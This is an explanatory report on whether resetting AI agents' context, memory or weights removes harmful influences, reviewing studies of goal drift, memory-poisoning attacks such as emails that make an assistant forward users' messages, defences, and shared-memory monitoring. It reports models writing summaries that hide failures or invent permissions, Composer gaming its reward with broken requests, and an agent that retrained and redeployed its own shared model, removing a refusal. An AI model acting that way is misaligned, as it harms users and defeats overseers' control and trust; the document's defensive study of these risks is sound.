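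Medical conversations show a similar decline. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a test based on real patients' questions, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the opening question to 59.0 on the next. Claude Haiku lost 25 points by the third. A patient's later questions may be harder than the first, which would account for some of the fall. A reset wouldn't obviously help either, since the follow-up questions depend on what the patient has already said.

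### Drifting away from the goal

An agent can also drift from its goal, meaning it gradually stops pursuing the objective it received at the start. Arike and colleagues measured this for their *Technical Report* (2025) over contexts of more than 100,000 tokens. In one of their tests, an agent managing a simulated investment fund has a goal such as maximizing profit, while news and messages push it towards a competing one, such as cutting emissions. All the models they tested tended to drift. The longer an agent's context grew, the more readily it continued patterns in the earlier text.

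Newer models resist this pressure better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, used the same simulation and scored drift at each step as

0.5 − 0.5 × (A − B) / T

where A is the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal, B is the money in stocks that serve the competing goal, and T is the total budget. For a fully invested fund, this is the share of money in the wrong stocks. Over 30 steps, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted, while the newer models stayed at or near zero.

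Menon and colleagues then gave the newer models the whole history of a GPT-4o-mini agent that had drifted and had them take over. Qwen3-235B and Gemini-2.5-Flash generally continued the drift. Some versions that reason before answering identified the right goal but struggled to get back to it. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted the drift across the settings. The same models had behaved well with the same instructions when they didn't have the drifted history, which is evidence for the value of a fresh context.

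Changing the instructions is a weaker remedy than clearing the context. When Menon and colleagues rewrote the goal in the system prompt but left the conversation in place, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal immediately.

Clearing the context would also leave some effects in place. In another version of the test, the agent had to cut emissions for a while and then return to profit. Most models responded to the change by putting new money into profitable stocks, but many didn't sell the stocks they already held. Those holdings are part of the agent's environment, so they would still be there in a new session.

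The evidence on drift has limits. Menon and colleagues ran each version of the fund only ten times, and none of the models they tested is current. When they moved the test to a simulated emergency room, the effect of an inherited history depended heavily on the setting.

### Microsoft's limit on Bing conversations

The best-known use of resets to keep a model stable came before agents were common. In February 2023 Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to a limited group of users, some of whom published long conversations in which it became hostile or said it loved them. Microsoft said that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive or reply in a tone the company hadn't intended.

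On 17 February Microsoft limited Bing users to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, a turn being one question and one reply. Users who reached the session limit had to start a new topic, and Bing cleared the context. Microsoft said that the vast majority of people found their answer within five turns, so the limit made little difference to most of them. But it made long pieces of work much harder, and users complained. Four days later Microsoft raised the limits to 6 and 60, and by June it allowed 30 turns per session and 300 per day.

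Microsoft's limit reset each conversation after a fixed number of turns, whether or not there was any sign of trouble. It applied to all users alike because Microsoft couldn't yet tell which long conversations would go wrong. Microsoft was also adjusting the chatbot during those months, so the later, looser limits don't show how much of the problem the short sessions had solved.

### A fresh context with a note, or a compressed history

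Engineers who build long-running agents face a similar choice every time the context fills up. They can compress the history and let the same agent continue, or clear it and start a new agent with a handoff note, which may carry harmful material across.

An engineering post from Anthropic explains why the company first chose fresh starts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed what the post calls "context anxiety", wrapping up its work early as it approached what it took to be its context limit. Compaction didn't fix this, so Anthropic had its harness clear the context completely and give a new agent a structured note on the state of the work and the next steps. This made the harness more complicated and slower, used more tokens, and worked only if the note contained enough for the next agent to continue the job.

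The early wrapping up largely disappeared with Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic removed the resets, ran its agents in one continuous session with automatic compaction, and later called the resets "dead weight". These are engineers' observations from building applications, not a controlled comparison, but they suggest that a reset added for performance can become unnecessary within one model generation. A reset added for safety is different, because an agent that no longer wraps up early can still have an injected instruction in its context.

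The timing of a reset also matters. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that harnesses usually compress the history either when the context is nearly full or at fixed intervals. If the harness waits until the context is nearly full, the agent works for many steps with stale and mistaken text in its context. Compressing at fixed intervals can interrupt the agent partway through a step and delete something it was about to use. Resetting at the end of a task, where teams can, would avoid the second problem.

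Frequent clearing may hurt performance much less than the results of Chen and colleagues imply. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models lost little or no accuracy on long tasks when frequent compaction kept their contexts short. On long software tasks, performance didn't collapse even when each context allowed only one action. The main experiments used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The paper also found that generating text with a 256,000-token window cost 3.6 to 7 times as much as with a 16,000-token window, depending on the model.

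The two studies used very different amounts of compression. The average coding run in *CompAct-Bench* was only 8,800 tokens long, and a summary one-tenth the length of the history would often be a few hundred tokens. Belcak and colleagues consider a context of roughly 16,000 to 50,000 tokens short, and one that size would have held the entire average run. The losses that Chen and colleagues measured may therefore come largely from compressing the history so heavily, and a team that lets its agents write longer handoff notes could expect to lose less.

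The right amount of history also depends on the model. Epoch AI ran five models on its board game, with compaction either at 250,000 tokens or near the context limit. Compacting earlier raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points and Claude Opus 5's by 4.3, made almost no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol's, and lowered Claude Fable 5's by 11.9. Epoch AI therefore now lets Fable models fill 90% of their context before compaction, and compacts at 250,000 tokens for all other models.

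## Can an agent keep what it has learned and lose only what is harmful?

A team that clears an agent's context usually wants a handoff note so the next session can continue the work. On Friday the payment team would like that note to include the fact that the tests need a local database, but not the claim that the build needs the telemetry package. The agent treats both as true and would state them equally plainly. Any method that preserves the useful sentence through a reset can also preserve the harmful one.

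Handoff notes also get harder to check as they are allowed to hold more. Suppose the harness allows only three fields in a note: the stage the job has reached (one of five), the result of the last test run (passed, failed or not run), and whether a person needs to decide something. Only 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 notes are possible, so the team could start the agent from each of them and see how it behaves. A fourth field for the next file to convert, chosen from a list of 200, raises the number to 6,000, which a team could still test automatically. Nobody can test every possible 300-word note, so somebody has to read and judge each note the agent writes, and a tip about leaving out warnings looks like ordinary advice. But the four-field note can't record what the agent learned about the local database unless somebody added a field for it beforehand.

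### Handoff notes, from free text to fixed fields

Codex writes its compaction summary as free text. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the instruction, which asks for progress and key decisions, important constraints and user preferences, the remaining steps, and any critical data. A preface then tells the next model to build on the work already done. An injected requirement would count as an important constraint.

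*Facts Without Rules* (2026) compares open-ended summaries with three stricter kinds: summaries with a short length limit, summaries that follow a template separating operational facts from local context, and summaries that follow a typed schema, in which each item has to go into a named field.

Using fixed fields need not have large drawbacks. KC and Budathoki (2026, *Handoff Debt*) interrupted a coding agent at 181 points in 75 real software tasks, left the files as they were, and had a second agent finish the job. This successor received the files alone or with one of three kinds of record. The table gives the results for two of the three successor models, counting each action by the model or result from a tool as one event.

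| What the successor received | Solved (Qwen) | Median events (Qwen) | Solved (Devstral) | Median events (Devstral) | First prompt, in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 46.4% | 99 | 34.3% | 175 | 7,200 |
| Files and free-text notes | 51.4% | 53 | 43.6% | 123 | 9,800 |
| Files and fixed-field notes | 50.8% | 55 | 44.8% | 125 | 10,000 |
| Files and the full log | 52.5% | 41 | 49.2% | 73 | 87,000 |

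Both kinds of note saved a lot of effort, and the difference between them was small. They reliably raised the share of solved tasks only for Devstral. So the main downside of passing on no notes is repeated work, at least when the files survive.

The fixed-field notes were no shorter than the free-text ones, and the first agent still wrote some of the fields, so an attacker would have had room for a sentence or two. Their advantage is that the harness filled in several fields from its own records, such as the changed files and the last test command, and an agent can't insert a false requirement into a field it doesn't write. KC and Budathoki's study had no attacker, so it didn't test whether this protects the successor.

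The best evidence that strict fields stop injections comes from *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), which uses them within a single task. The main agent starts a separate worker for each tool call. The worker reads the web page or email and returns only values that match a schema, so the page or email itself never enters the main agent's context. This is much like resetting an agent after every tool call and giving it a short handoff note. On AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, the separation alone held the attack success rate to 2.19%, and two further checks lowered it to 0.78%. The agents also completed slightly more ordinary tasks than undefended ones, 64.4% against 63.5%.

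In the payment service, a worker could return the name and version of a package that fixes the error. The telemetry package also has a valid name and version, so it would pass. The fields still help because the harness can check whether a package is on the company's approved list, instead of making a vague judgement about whether a note is safe.

Long jobs need many handoffs, and the notes get worse along the way. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) found that most of the loss comes from summarizing earlier summaries, and that writing each summary from the original record removes it. But this creates a safety risk, because the original record includes the forum page, so the agent rereads the injected line every time it writes a note.

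### Notes that contain rules nobody made

An agent can also write a harmful note with no attacker involved. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) cites OpenAI reports on summaries that the company's models wrote during training. Some contained instructions to hide failures or to invent missing data without disclosing it. OpenAI flagged these in 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's, and said that better grading later lowered the rate.

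Chu measured a milder fault in small open models. Each task came with a ledger of the actions the agent was allowed to take, so Chu could check the summaries against it. On new tasks, two AI readers confirmed an invented restriction in 1.2% of Qwen3-8B's summaries and 2.4% of gpt-oss-20b's, and a false permission in 0.1% and 1.3%, respectively. In one case, somebody approved renaming an item and withdrew the approval two steps later. The summary recorded only the approval, with a condition attached, and the next instance renamed the item in two of four runs. When Chu replaced that sentence of the summary with filler, the next instance never renamed the item.

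Across 120 runs that started from false permissions, replacing those permissions cut unauthorized actions from 24 to 7. In a later set of 48 runs, they fell only from 17 to 11, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Even a low rate of false permissions can add up, because an agent that works for weeks may compact its context dozens of times. If 1.3% of summaries contain a false permission and the summaries are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 summaries contains one is 1 − 0.987<sup>50</sup>, or about 48%.

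Chu removed most of the invented restrictions by changing one sentence in the standing instructions. Replacing "Some actions need approval." with a sentence that explained where such requirements come from cut the rate on new tasks from 1.8% to 0.3%. Adding the true permissions next to a planted false one worked less well, only partly overriding it. A team is better off keeping permissions out of handoff notes and having the harness load them from a record that the agent can't edit.

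### Four ways to protect a long-term memory, and what each one breaks

A coding job may need only a short note, but a personal assistant's memory grows for months, and much of its value lies in details that nobody could have planned a field for. *Trojan Hippo* (Piet, Das and colleagues, 2026) studies how to protect such a memory in an email assistant. The attacker sends one email, and the assistant saves part of it when the user asks to see the inbox. The saved entry does nothing until the user mentions money, health, legal trouble, taxes or identity documents. It then gets the assistant to email the user's message to the attacker. Unlike the text in *Zombie Agents*, which survived by having the agent rewrite it, this entry only has to stay in memory.

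The researchers tested four kinds of memory: a list that the assistant edits, the fact-extracting system Mem0, a searchable store of past conversations, and a long context that keeps the history. A program evolved the attack emails separately for each topic, memory and defence, and the researchers tested the best ones on 20 new cases per configuration. After 100 harmless sessions, the attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro still succeeded in 80% of cases with Mem0, 85% with the list or the searchable store, and 100% with the long context. Success rates on GPT-5-mini ranged more widely, from 15% to 85%. Neither model is current, but the emails that worked on GPT-5-mini also worked unchanged in 70% of cases on the larger GPT-5 with a searchable store.

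Piet and colleagues then tested four defences on seven kinds of ordinary task. The table shows the results for Gemini with the searchable store, the memory that worked best when not under attack.

| Defence | Attack success | Average task success | Tasks that suffered most |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 99% | |
| Save only the user's own messages | 5% | 89% | Recalling the assistant's earlier advice: 95% to 25% |
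| Stop saving once the assistant has read the inbox | 5% | 71% | Recalling what the user said afterwards: 100% to 0%; using it in a reply: 95% to 0% |
| Cut every entry to 80 characters | 30% | 89% | Replies that add facts from earlier sessions: 100% to 70% |
| Block sending after contact with untrusted text | 0% | 71% | Sending a reply the user has dictated: 100% to 0%; replying with details from memory: 95% to 0% |
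| No memory at all | 5% | 18% | Everything except dictated replies: 15% or less |

**Saving only the user's messages** keeps out the email, because the attacker doesn't write those messages, but it also discards everything the assistant worked out. If the assistant recommends a plant for the garden and the user asks a week later what they decided on, the assistant has no record of it. With GPT-5-mini, success on such tasks fell from 100% to 0%. The defence doesn't work for the editable list, because the assistant writes that list and an injected instruction can change what it writes.

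If the assistant stops saving anything once it opens the inbox, it loses whatever the user says later in the session. A user who checks email and then mentions the budget for an event will have to mention it again in the next session.

The **80-character limit** breaks up long planted instructions, but short ones still fit. The attack on Gemini's editable list succeeded 85% of the time, the same as with no defence. The limit also damages ordinary entries in a less predictable way, and with Mem0 it lowered recall of the assistant's advice from 95% to 25%.

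**Blocking messages** is the only one of the four that comes with a proof. Reading the inbox marks a session as untrusted until it ends. Anything the assistant saves after that gets the same mark, and any later session that retrieves a marked entry becomes untrusted too. An untrusted session can't send email. The planted text has to come from the inbox, so its entry is marked. It can't do anything until a session retrieves it, and that session then can't send email. The drawback is that a user who opens a meeting invitation and dictates "see you at 4pm" has to send the reply by hand. Replies that add facts from earlier sessions still scored 100%, although Piet and colleagues expected the policy to block them, so the policy's 71% average may be somewhat too high.

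Across both models and all four memories, the attack succeeded in at most 5% of cases in 23 of the 28 defended configurations. The last row of the table is the most relevant to resets. An assistant with no memory, which is the same as one its operators completely reset after every session, completed 18% of the tasks. An assistant that saved only the user's own messages in the searchable store completed 89%, and the attack succeeded no more often.

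The best defence depends on what people use the assistant for. Piet and colleagues weighted the tasks for three kinds of user. Saving only the user's messages came out best for people who handle a lot of email, while stopping the assistant from writing to memory after it reads the inbox suited people who mostly want to recall things. They had no real usage data, so they made up the weights.

For the payment agent, a rule against saving notes after reading the web would have kept Monday's note about the database and prevented Wednesday's note about the package, but it would not have affected the build file. Stopping data from leaving would also be harder than with the email assistant, which could send data out through only three tools. An agent with a command line can send data out in many ways, including by installing a package.

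### Where in the chain a defence acts

Piet and colleagues tested defences built for memory. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) compared six defences that act at different points, in 5,040 runs on nine open models. Half of the runs contained no attack. In the others, the agent read a forged compliance memo in the company's document store, with an instruction to copy outgoing emails to an "auditor". The agent saved the rule in its first session, did two unrelated tasks, and had to draft a project update in a fourth session.

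Two of the defences filtered only the user's request, so they missed the memo, which came from the document store. Two others inspected the retrieved documents, one with a small trained classifier and one with a small language model. Both passed the memo every time, apparently because it read like a real regulation. Three much larger models, which Leong tried separately as judges, flagged it. The fifth defence added security rules to the agent's standing instructions, such as never emailing an address the user hadn't given. On the seven models whose results Leong trusted, the attack succeeded in every run under all five defences.

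The sixth removed the tool that looks up saved facts, and the attack success rate on those seven models fell to 0%. This is in effect a memory reset that leaves the memory on disk. Leong found that ordinary work did not suffer, but the ordinary task was a single session that needed no memory, so the effect on work that does need it is unknown. The no-memory row in Piet and colleagues' results gives some idea of that effect.

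In a separate test on models hosted by Amazon, some got around the missing tool by searching the document store again, finding the memo and following it. This happened in 39 of 40 runs with a large Mistral model, 22 with gpt-oss-120b and 13 with GLM-5. Removing document search as well stopped the attack in all 905 runs with two OpenAI models.

Leong also tested a defense closer to removing only the harmful part. The agent kept its lookup tool, but a filter deleted any instructions about where to send things from each saved fact, as well as any email address the user hadn't mentioned in the current message. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 0% on the three models with reliable results. An attacker who knew about the filter could get past it by encoding the address, and the filter doesn't cover text from the document store.

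The nine models in the main experiment were chosen because they had saved the planted rule in earlier tests, so the high rates don't describe models in general. In October 2026 Leong also tested 29 commercial models without any defence. Seven sent the data to the attacker in at least nine of ten runs, and eleven more did so sometimes. Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models mostly refused to save the rule. GPT-5.4 saved it in all 40 runs but never sent anything. When Leong asked it to send an email instead of drafting one, it copied the attacker in all 20 runs. An entry that has caused no trouble for months may therefore still cause harm when the agent gets a different request.

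### Turning down suspicious memories

All of these defences try to keep bad entries out of memory or stop them from having an effect. A team that discovers the contamination late has to repair the memory, ideally without deleting all of it. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called DREAM that gives each entry a weight between 0 and 1. When the agent searches its memory, the harness multiplies each entry's similarity to the request by its weight, so an entry with a weight near 0 stays in the database but is almost never retrieved.

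Between tasks, DREAM looks for suspicious entries. Memory systems store each entry as a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. DREAM adds a little random noise to those numbers and checks whether the entry still resembles itself and still stands apart from the average entry. Earlier research had found that planted entries tend to be less stable. An entry that scores well below the others gains a suspicion score s, and its weight w shrinks each round:

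w → w × e<sup>−λ</sup>, where λ = λ<sub>0</sub>(1 + ks)(1 − c)

Here c records how useful the entry has been in past tasks, and λ<sub>0</sub> and k are settings. With the values the researchers used for one agent, λ<sub>0</sub> = 0.4 and k = 10, an entry with the highest suspicion and no record of usefulness has λ = 4.4, and a single round cuts its weight to about 1% of what it was. Entries that look stable and have proved useful recover instead:

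w → w + α(1 − w)

The setting α decides how quickly. At α = 0.6, each round closes 60% of the gap to full weight.

The researchers tested DREAM on an agent that answers questions about patient records, after planting four bad entries in its memory. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 2%, and accuracy on ordinary questions rose from 71% to 85%. When they set α to 0, which stopped DREAM from restoring harmless memories it had suppressed by mistake, the attack success rate stayed at 2% but accuracy fell to 67%, below the undefended agent's 71%. The gain in accuracy therefore depended on restoring those memories.

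The 85% calls for some caution because it appears only at α = 0.6. Accuracy was 73% at 0.5 and 0.7, and it also averaged about 73% over the other eight non-zero settings. Restoring memories therefore seems to add about six points, with the rest of the gain coming from a lucky setting. On a second agent, which answers general knowledge questions, accuracy ranged from 31% to 61% depending on the settings. A team would need a good set of test questions to choose the settings, and few teams will have one for an agent that has been learning their business.

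DREAM also assesses an entry by its position among the others, not by its meaning. This worked against optimized triggers and against an attack that plants entries through ordinary-looking requests, cutting the second attack's success rate from 91% to 2%. Nobody has tested it on an agent's own bad habits, which may look like any other note. Because only entries with a good record of use recover, a harmless note the agent rarely needs, such as a rule for the year-end accounts, could fade along with the bad ones. Liu and colleagues add that an attacker who knew how the check works could try to write entries that pass it, though they consider this difficult in practice.

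### Undoing only what came from one bad entry

If the team knows where the trouble started, it doesn't have to guess which entries are bad. In *Selective Revocation and Replay*, Uyar describes an agent whose harness records which earlier items each saved item came from. Once somebody identifies a bad source, the harness follows these links and revokes every saved item that descends from it. Some of those items combine good and bad material, so the harness repeats the step that wrote them without the bad input. If it can't do that safely, it rolls the whole memory back to an earlier point and replays everything since.

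Uyar's best example is a travel assistant that reads a malicious reference file. The assistant saves a note to consult a restricted file for reimbursements, and also the correct fact that contractors get $45 a day for meals. To recover, the harness revokes four items and repeats two steps. The assistant then uses the public travel policy again and still has the meal limit.

Uyar compared this with simpler recovery methods on eight scripted task chains. Each chain contained an attack, some useful learning, and then a check on both.

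| Recovery | Attack still works | Useful facts recalled | Model calls afterwards, separate entries | Model calls afterwards, running summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 0% | 8 | 8 |
| Delete only the bad source | No | 0% | 8 | 8 |
| Delete everything | No | 0% | 8 | 8 |
| Revoke descendants, repeat nothing | No | 0% | 8 | 8 |
| Roll back and replay | No | 75% | 17 | 17 |
| Revoke and repeat selectively | No | 75% | 9 | 17 |

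Rollback kept as much as selective recovery did but took more calls. Beyond the eight calls made in every case, selective recovery added one and rollback added nine. Selective recovery saved no calls when the agent kept a single running summary instead of separate entries. Each version of the summary is built from the previous one, so the bad source had affected everything written after it, and the harness fell back to a full rollback every time.

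The payment agent would probably have the same problem. It opened the forum page on Wednesday and kept it in its context, so a cautious harness would have to treat every later note as derived from that page. Selective recovery would then be no more selective than restoring Tuesday night's state. Selective recovery preserves more when an agent reads in short, separate sessions, because most items then have no link to the harmful page.

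Uyar states that the method requires every influence on later sessions to pass through recorded items, the record of links to be complete, the list of suspected sources to include all the real ones, and a step repeated on the same input to give the same result. The last condition rarely holds exactly for language models. Uyar's main comparison used a scripted stand-in for the model, and the test with a real model covered two task chains, three times each. The method also doesn't detect anything or undo what happened outside the memory.

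### Cheaper measures for shared memory

Finding a bad source is especially hard when there was no attacker. Mallen's Redwood Research post on misaligned aims spreading through shared memory lists countermeasures, most of them simple, including separate memories, instances without memory and periodic deletion. Mallen names no drawbacks for these three, but the evidence on what agents lose in a reset suggests some.

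A company can give its instances several separate memories instead of one. If 1,000 instances share ten memories equally, a harmful note reaches 100 of them. But a useful lesson also reaches only 100, so it has to be learned ten times to reach them all. The separation also gives little protection if the instances still share a code repository or a message board, as OpenAI's agents did.

Running some instances without memory fully protects them from harmful memories, but they also lose all the benefit of experience. A few such instances could still be useful as a comparison group. If the instances with memory start hiding test failures and those without it don't, the memory is the likely cause, and people can infer this without first finding the responsible note.

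Deleting the memory periodically limits how many generations of notes a bad idea can pass through. It also deletes useful notes, and the agents may pick up the same bad idea again. Before each deletion, a team can save a few lessons by having a person check them and then copying them into the standing instructions, but this brings back the work of reading notes.

People and monitoring software can read memory stored as plain text. Mallen expects that a company that insists on plain text may fall behind competitors whose agents store information in a denser form. Readable text can still hide things. A model may be able to pass on a preference through wording that looks harmless to a person. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos and colleagues tracked opinions whose wording changed as they spread, without anybody trying to hide them.

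Mallen also suggests asking the agent now and then whether its memory shows signs of a spreading idea. This is reasonable because the agent started out well behaved, but an agent that the idea has already convinced may see nothing to report. Counting how often agents refer to each note doesn't depend on their honesty, although a note they refer to often may simply be useful.

The most effective way around this is a monitor that runs on a copy of the same model without access to the shared memory. Because it never reads the notes, it can't pick up ideas from them. Mallen thinks such a monitor, together with the agent's own help and repeated safety audits, could remove much of the risk with little loss of performance. The monitor costs extra to run because it can't reuse the agent's computation. It may also miss problems or raise false alarms because it lacks context. If the payment agent skips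 a test, for example, the monitor can't tell whether a note explains that the test is broken or the agent has learned that reviewers don't check.

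## What happens to resets when a model's weights change during deployment?

A monitor that runs on a copy of the agent's model but never reads the agent's notes can't pick up bad ideas from them. That protection ends if the developer trains the model on its agents' experience, because the lessons then go into the weights that the monitor shares. Most resets have the same weakness. Starting a new session, emptying the memory or rebuilding the machine returns the job to the model with its current weights, which helps only if it is still the model the team trusted at the start.

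### How weights can change in use

The most familiar way for a deployed model's weights to change is periodic retraining. The developer collects conversations and ratings, trains a new version, tests it and releases it to everyone. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that this keeps training separate from use, since the model doesn't learn while people are talking to it.

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples, can also leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on instead. The usual method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Where the model has a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, LoRA adds the product of two smaller grids, one 4,096 by 8 and the other 8 by 4,096. Training then sets 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, about 0.4% as many. The 8 is the add-on's rank, and a higher rank lets the add-on learn more. A provider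 can keep a separate add-on for each customer and load it on top of the shared model.

A model's weights can also change while it works. In test-time training, the system adjusts some of them during a task. These changes act much like context if the system discards them afterwards, but last like any other training if it saves them. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes a newer method that needs no training, in which a model with 27 billion weights improved by editing them directly.

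Finally, a developer can train the model with reinforcement learning during live use. The system turns users' reactions into a score and adjusts the weights so that the model does more of what scored well.

| Kind of change | Who gets it | Reset that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic retraining | Every user of the new version | Return to the previous version |
| Add-on for one customer | That customer's instances | Remove the add-on |
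| Change at run time | One instance, unless the system saves it | End the task, or delete the saved change |
| Reinforcement learning from live use | Every user | Return to an earlier checkpoint |

Developers have a reason to want this, because notes may teach less than training does. Xu and colleagues consider a field with k basic concepts, in which an agent has to learn what happens when any two of them combine. An agent with frozen weights gets a pair right if its notes contain that pair, and otherwise gets it right at most a share a of the time. To be right on a share q of all pairs, it needs at least

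(q − a) / (1 − a) × k(k − 1)/2

stored examples. With 100 concepts, a = 0.5 and q = 0.9, that is 3,960 of the 4,950 possible pairs. A model that trains on the examples can learn the underlying rule, and the number it needs depends on how complicated the rule is. The advantage disappears if the frozen model can work out the rule from a few notes. Xu and colleagues haven't run the comparison on a leading model, so nobody knows how often it can.

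### Who does this now

AI models still rarely learn by changing their weights during use. In January 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote that this kind of learning had not arrived at scale for the leading models, and Xu and colleagues also call it uncommon in widely deployed agents.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, is the clearest exception. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of how they score it. An accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0, so showing a suggestion raises the average score only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect the data for the next step, whereas most other providers, by the same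 account, release a new model every few months. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

Tab only makes suggestions, but Cursor has since applied the method to Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the training cycle in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens of real use, turns users' reactions into scores, updates all the model's weights, tests the new version and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor could release up to 33 versions a week. In a comparison on live users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

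xAI may also update its model Grok faster than most. Basenor's *Grok 4.20 Is Live*, a retailer's blog post, quotes Elon Musk as saying that major upgrades land every week and links them to learning from real use. That is thin evidence, and a weekly upgrade could come from the software around the model.

### Updates that people can read and limit

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 essay, sorts updates by whether they are bounded and whether they are legible. An update is bounded if it can't carry the agent arbitrarily far from the checkpoint the developer tested, and legible if people can read what the agent has learned. Both are matters of degree. A short file of notes is bounded and legible. A LoRA add-on has a limited size, but nobody can read it. Composer's updates repeatedly change all the weights, so they are neither bounded nor legible, apart from whatever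 limit Cursor's tests impose.

When an agent's notes are legible, a team can see that the agent has changed its aims or that an idea is spreading between instances. It can also remove the notes if the agent has moved too far from the version the team tested. According to the essay, all the dangers of continual learning are much more severe when the team can do neither.

Text is riskier than weights in one respect, because an agent whose learning is all in a few files can copy them and start another agent with the same character, as the self-spreading texts in *Mind Viruses* did on a small scale. An agent whose learning is in its weights would have to steal them, and weights are much larger and usually better guarded. The essay still treats opaque shared memory as the greater worry. That seems right for anyone who relies on resets, since a team can at least find and delete the files on its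 own machines.

### A new session starts with the changed model

Composer has already learned bad habits this way. Cursor originally left out of training any example in which Composer sent a malformed tool request, such as a broken request to read a file. Composer learned to send broken requests on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a low score. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Without a correction, it would have edited less and less. Cursor fixed both problems by changing how it scored the model.

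A user who was tired of Composer's questions could not have ended the habit by starting a new session, because it came from training and not from the conversation. In Vaid's experiments on cheating, the fresh agents that took over cheated at about the baseline rate, but training had changed Composer's baseline itself.

The same could happen to the payment agent. Suppose the company trains its own model every night on the day's sessions and gives a session a high score if the build passes. Wednesday's build passed after the agent installed the telemetry package, so that night's training makes the model slightly more likely to follow lines like the one on the forum page. Even if the engineer starts a new session, deletes the notes and rebuilds the machine on Friday, the model will still be easier to fool. The effect of one session would probably be too small to notice, but an attacker could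 publish the line on many pages.

Xu and colleagues make the general point that training can carry poisoned notes into the weights. Unlike an injection saved as a note, an attack on the weights has to get through a training step, which protects a team that trains only on material from trusted sources. If the training data includes the agents' own notes and sessions, poisoned ones can get in too. They may then affect far more users, and they are harder to remove from the weights than from a database.

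Pooling interactions for training makes it more likely that something poisoned gets in. If one interaction in 10,000 leaves a poisoned entry and nobody catches it, an agent with 100 interactions has about a 1% chance of carrying one. A training run that pools 50,000 interactions from across the company has a 99% chance of including at least one, and would include five on average. Five bad examples among 50,000 may not change the model at all. That depends on how strongly each example influences training and whether they all teach the same behavior, as copies of a single attack would.

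### Skill and compromise sit in the same numbers

A team can delete a harmful document that an agent retrieves. But according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. The Initiative also notes that a model's safety training and its skills are not stored in separate weights. An update that teaches the model to use a new software library can therefore also make it less likely to refuse harmful requests.

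Methods that filter, fade or revoke single memories don't work on weight changes. The team could delete notes one at a time, but training merges thousands of sessions into a small change to each of billions of numbers, and no single number represents the telemetry package. If the engineer restores last week's checkpoint, the model loses its new tendency to follow planted instructions, but it also loses whatever it has learned since then about the payment service.

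It is uncertain how much of its safety training a model loses as it learns. In the February 2026 slides *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan considers forgetting less of a problem than it used to be, because large models have more spare capacity, developers can mix older training data into each update, and add-ons change fewer numbers. But Chan also quotes a finding that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets can weaken a model's safety training. In another example from the slides, Jack Morris trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on a small collection of web text and turned it back into something like a "base" model, one without the later training that makes it an assistant.

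### A coding agent that replaced its own model

Until now, the developer has decided when the weights change. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026 by the AI security company Irregular, describes experiments in which an agent made that decision. Irregular used an open-weights model, one that anybody can download and run. One instance powered a coding agent, and another powered an application that the agent had to maintain. Both loaded from the same checkpoint, as they might at a company that runs its own model for several jobs.

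The application translated plain requests, such as adding a column that subtracts a number from each rating, into kelp, a query language Irregular had made up. The model had therefore never seen kelp, and the application scored 0% on a set of test queries. Irregular told the coding agent that users were getting wrong answers and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. The instructions did not mention training, changing weights or releasing a new model. The agent had access to the application's code, tools for testing it, training software, the model's weights and the means to deploy a new model.

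The agent traced the errors to the shared model, fine-tuned it, and deployed the new version. This replaced the model that the application used and that later instances of the coding agent would run on.

Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had the weights and training tools, and less likely when the application's own code offered a clear fix. More capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the repository hinted at training, but they were less reliable at carrying out the whole update. Retraining was also a sensible choice in this environment because the model didn't know the language and the agent had everything needed to teach it. A company whose agents can't write to the weights wouldn't face this problem in the same form.

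In one of Irregular's experiments with such an update, the new model could reproduce sensitive information from its training without access to the original source. In another, the training removed a refusal the model had learned earlier. Both changes reached every service and coding agent that used the shared model.

Most resets on Friday's list don't undo a change to the weights. A new session of the coding agent runs on the model that the last session trained. Deleting the file that held a secret doesn't delete the secret from the weights. A rebuilt machine loads whatever model is now in service, so if the team treats that model as part of the clean state, the agent has written its own clean state. The case for resets depends partly on something outside the agent's influence restoring the starting point, and here the agent changed the starting point while doing an ordinary repair.

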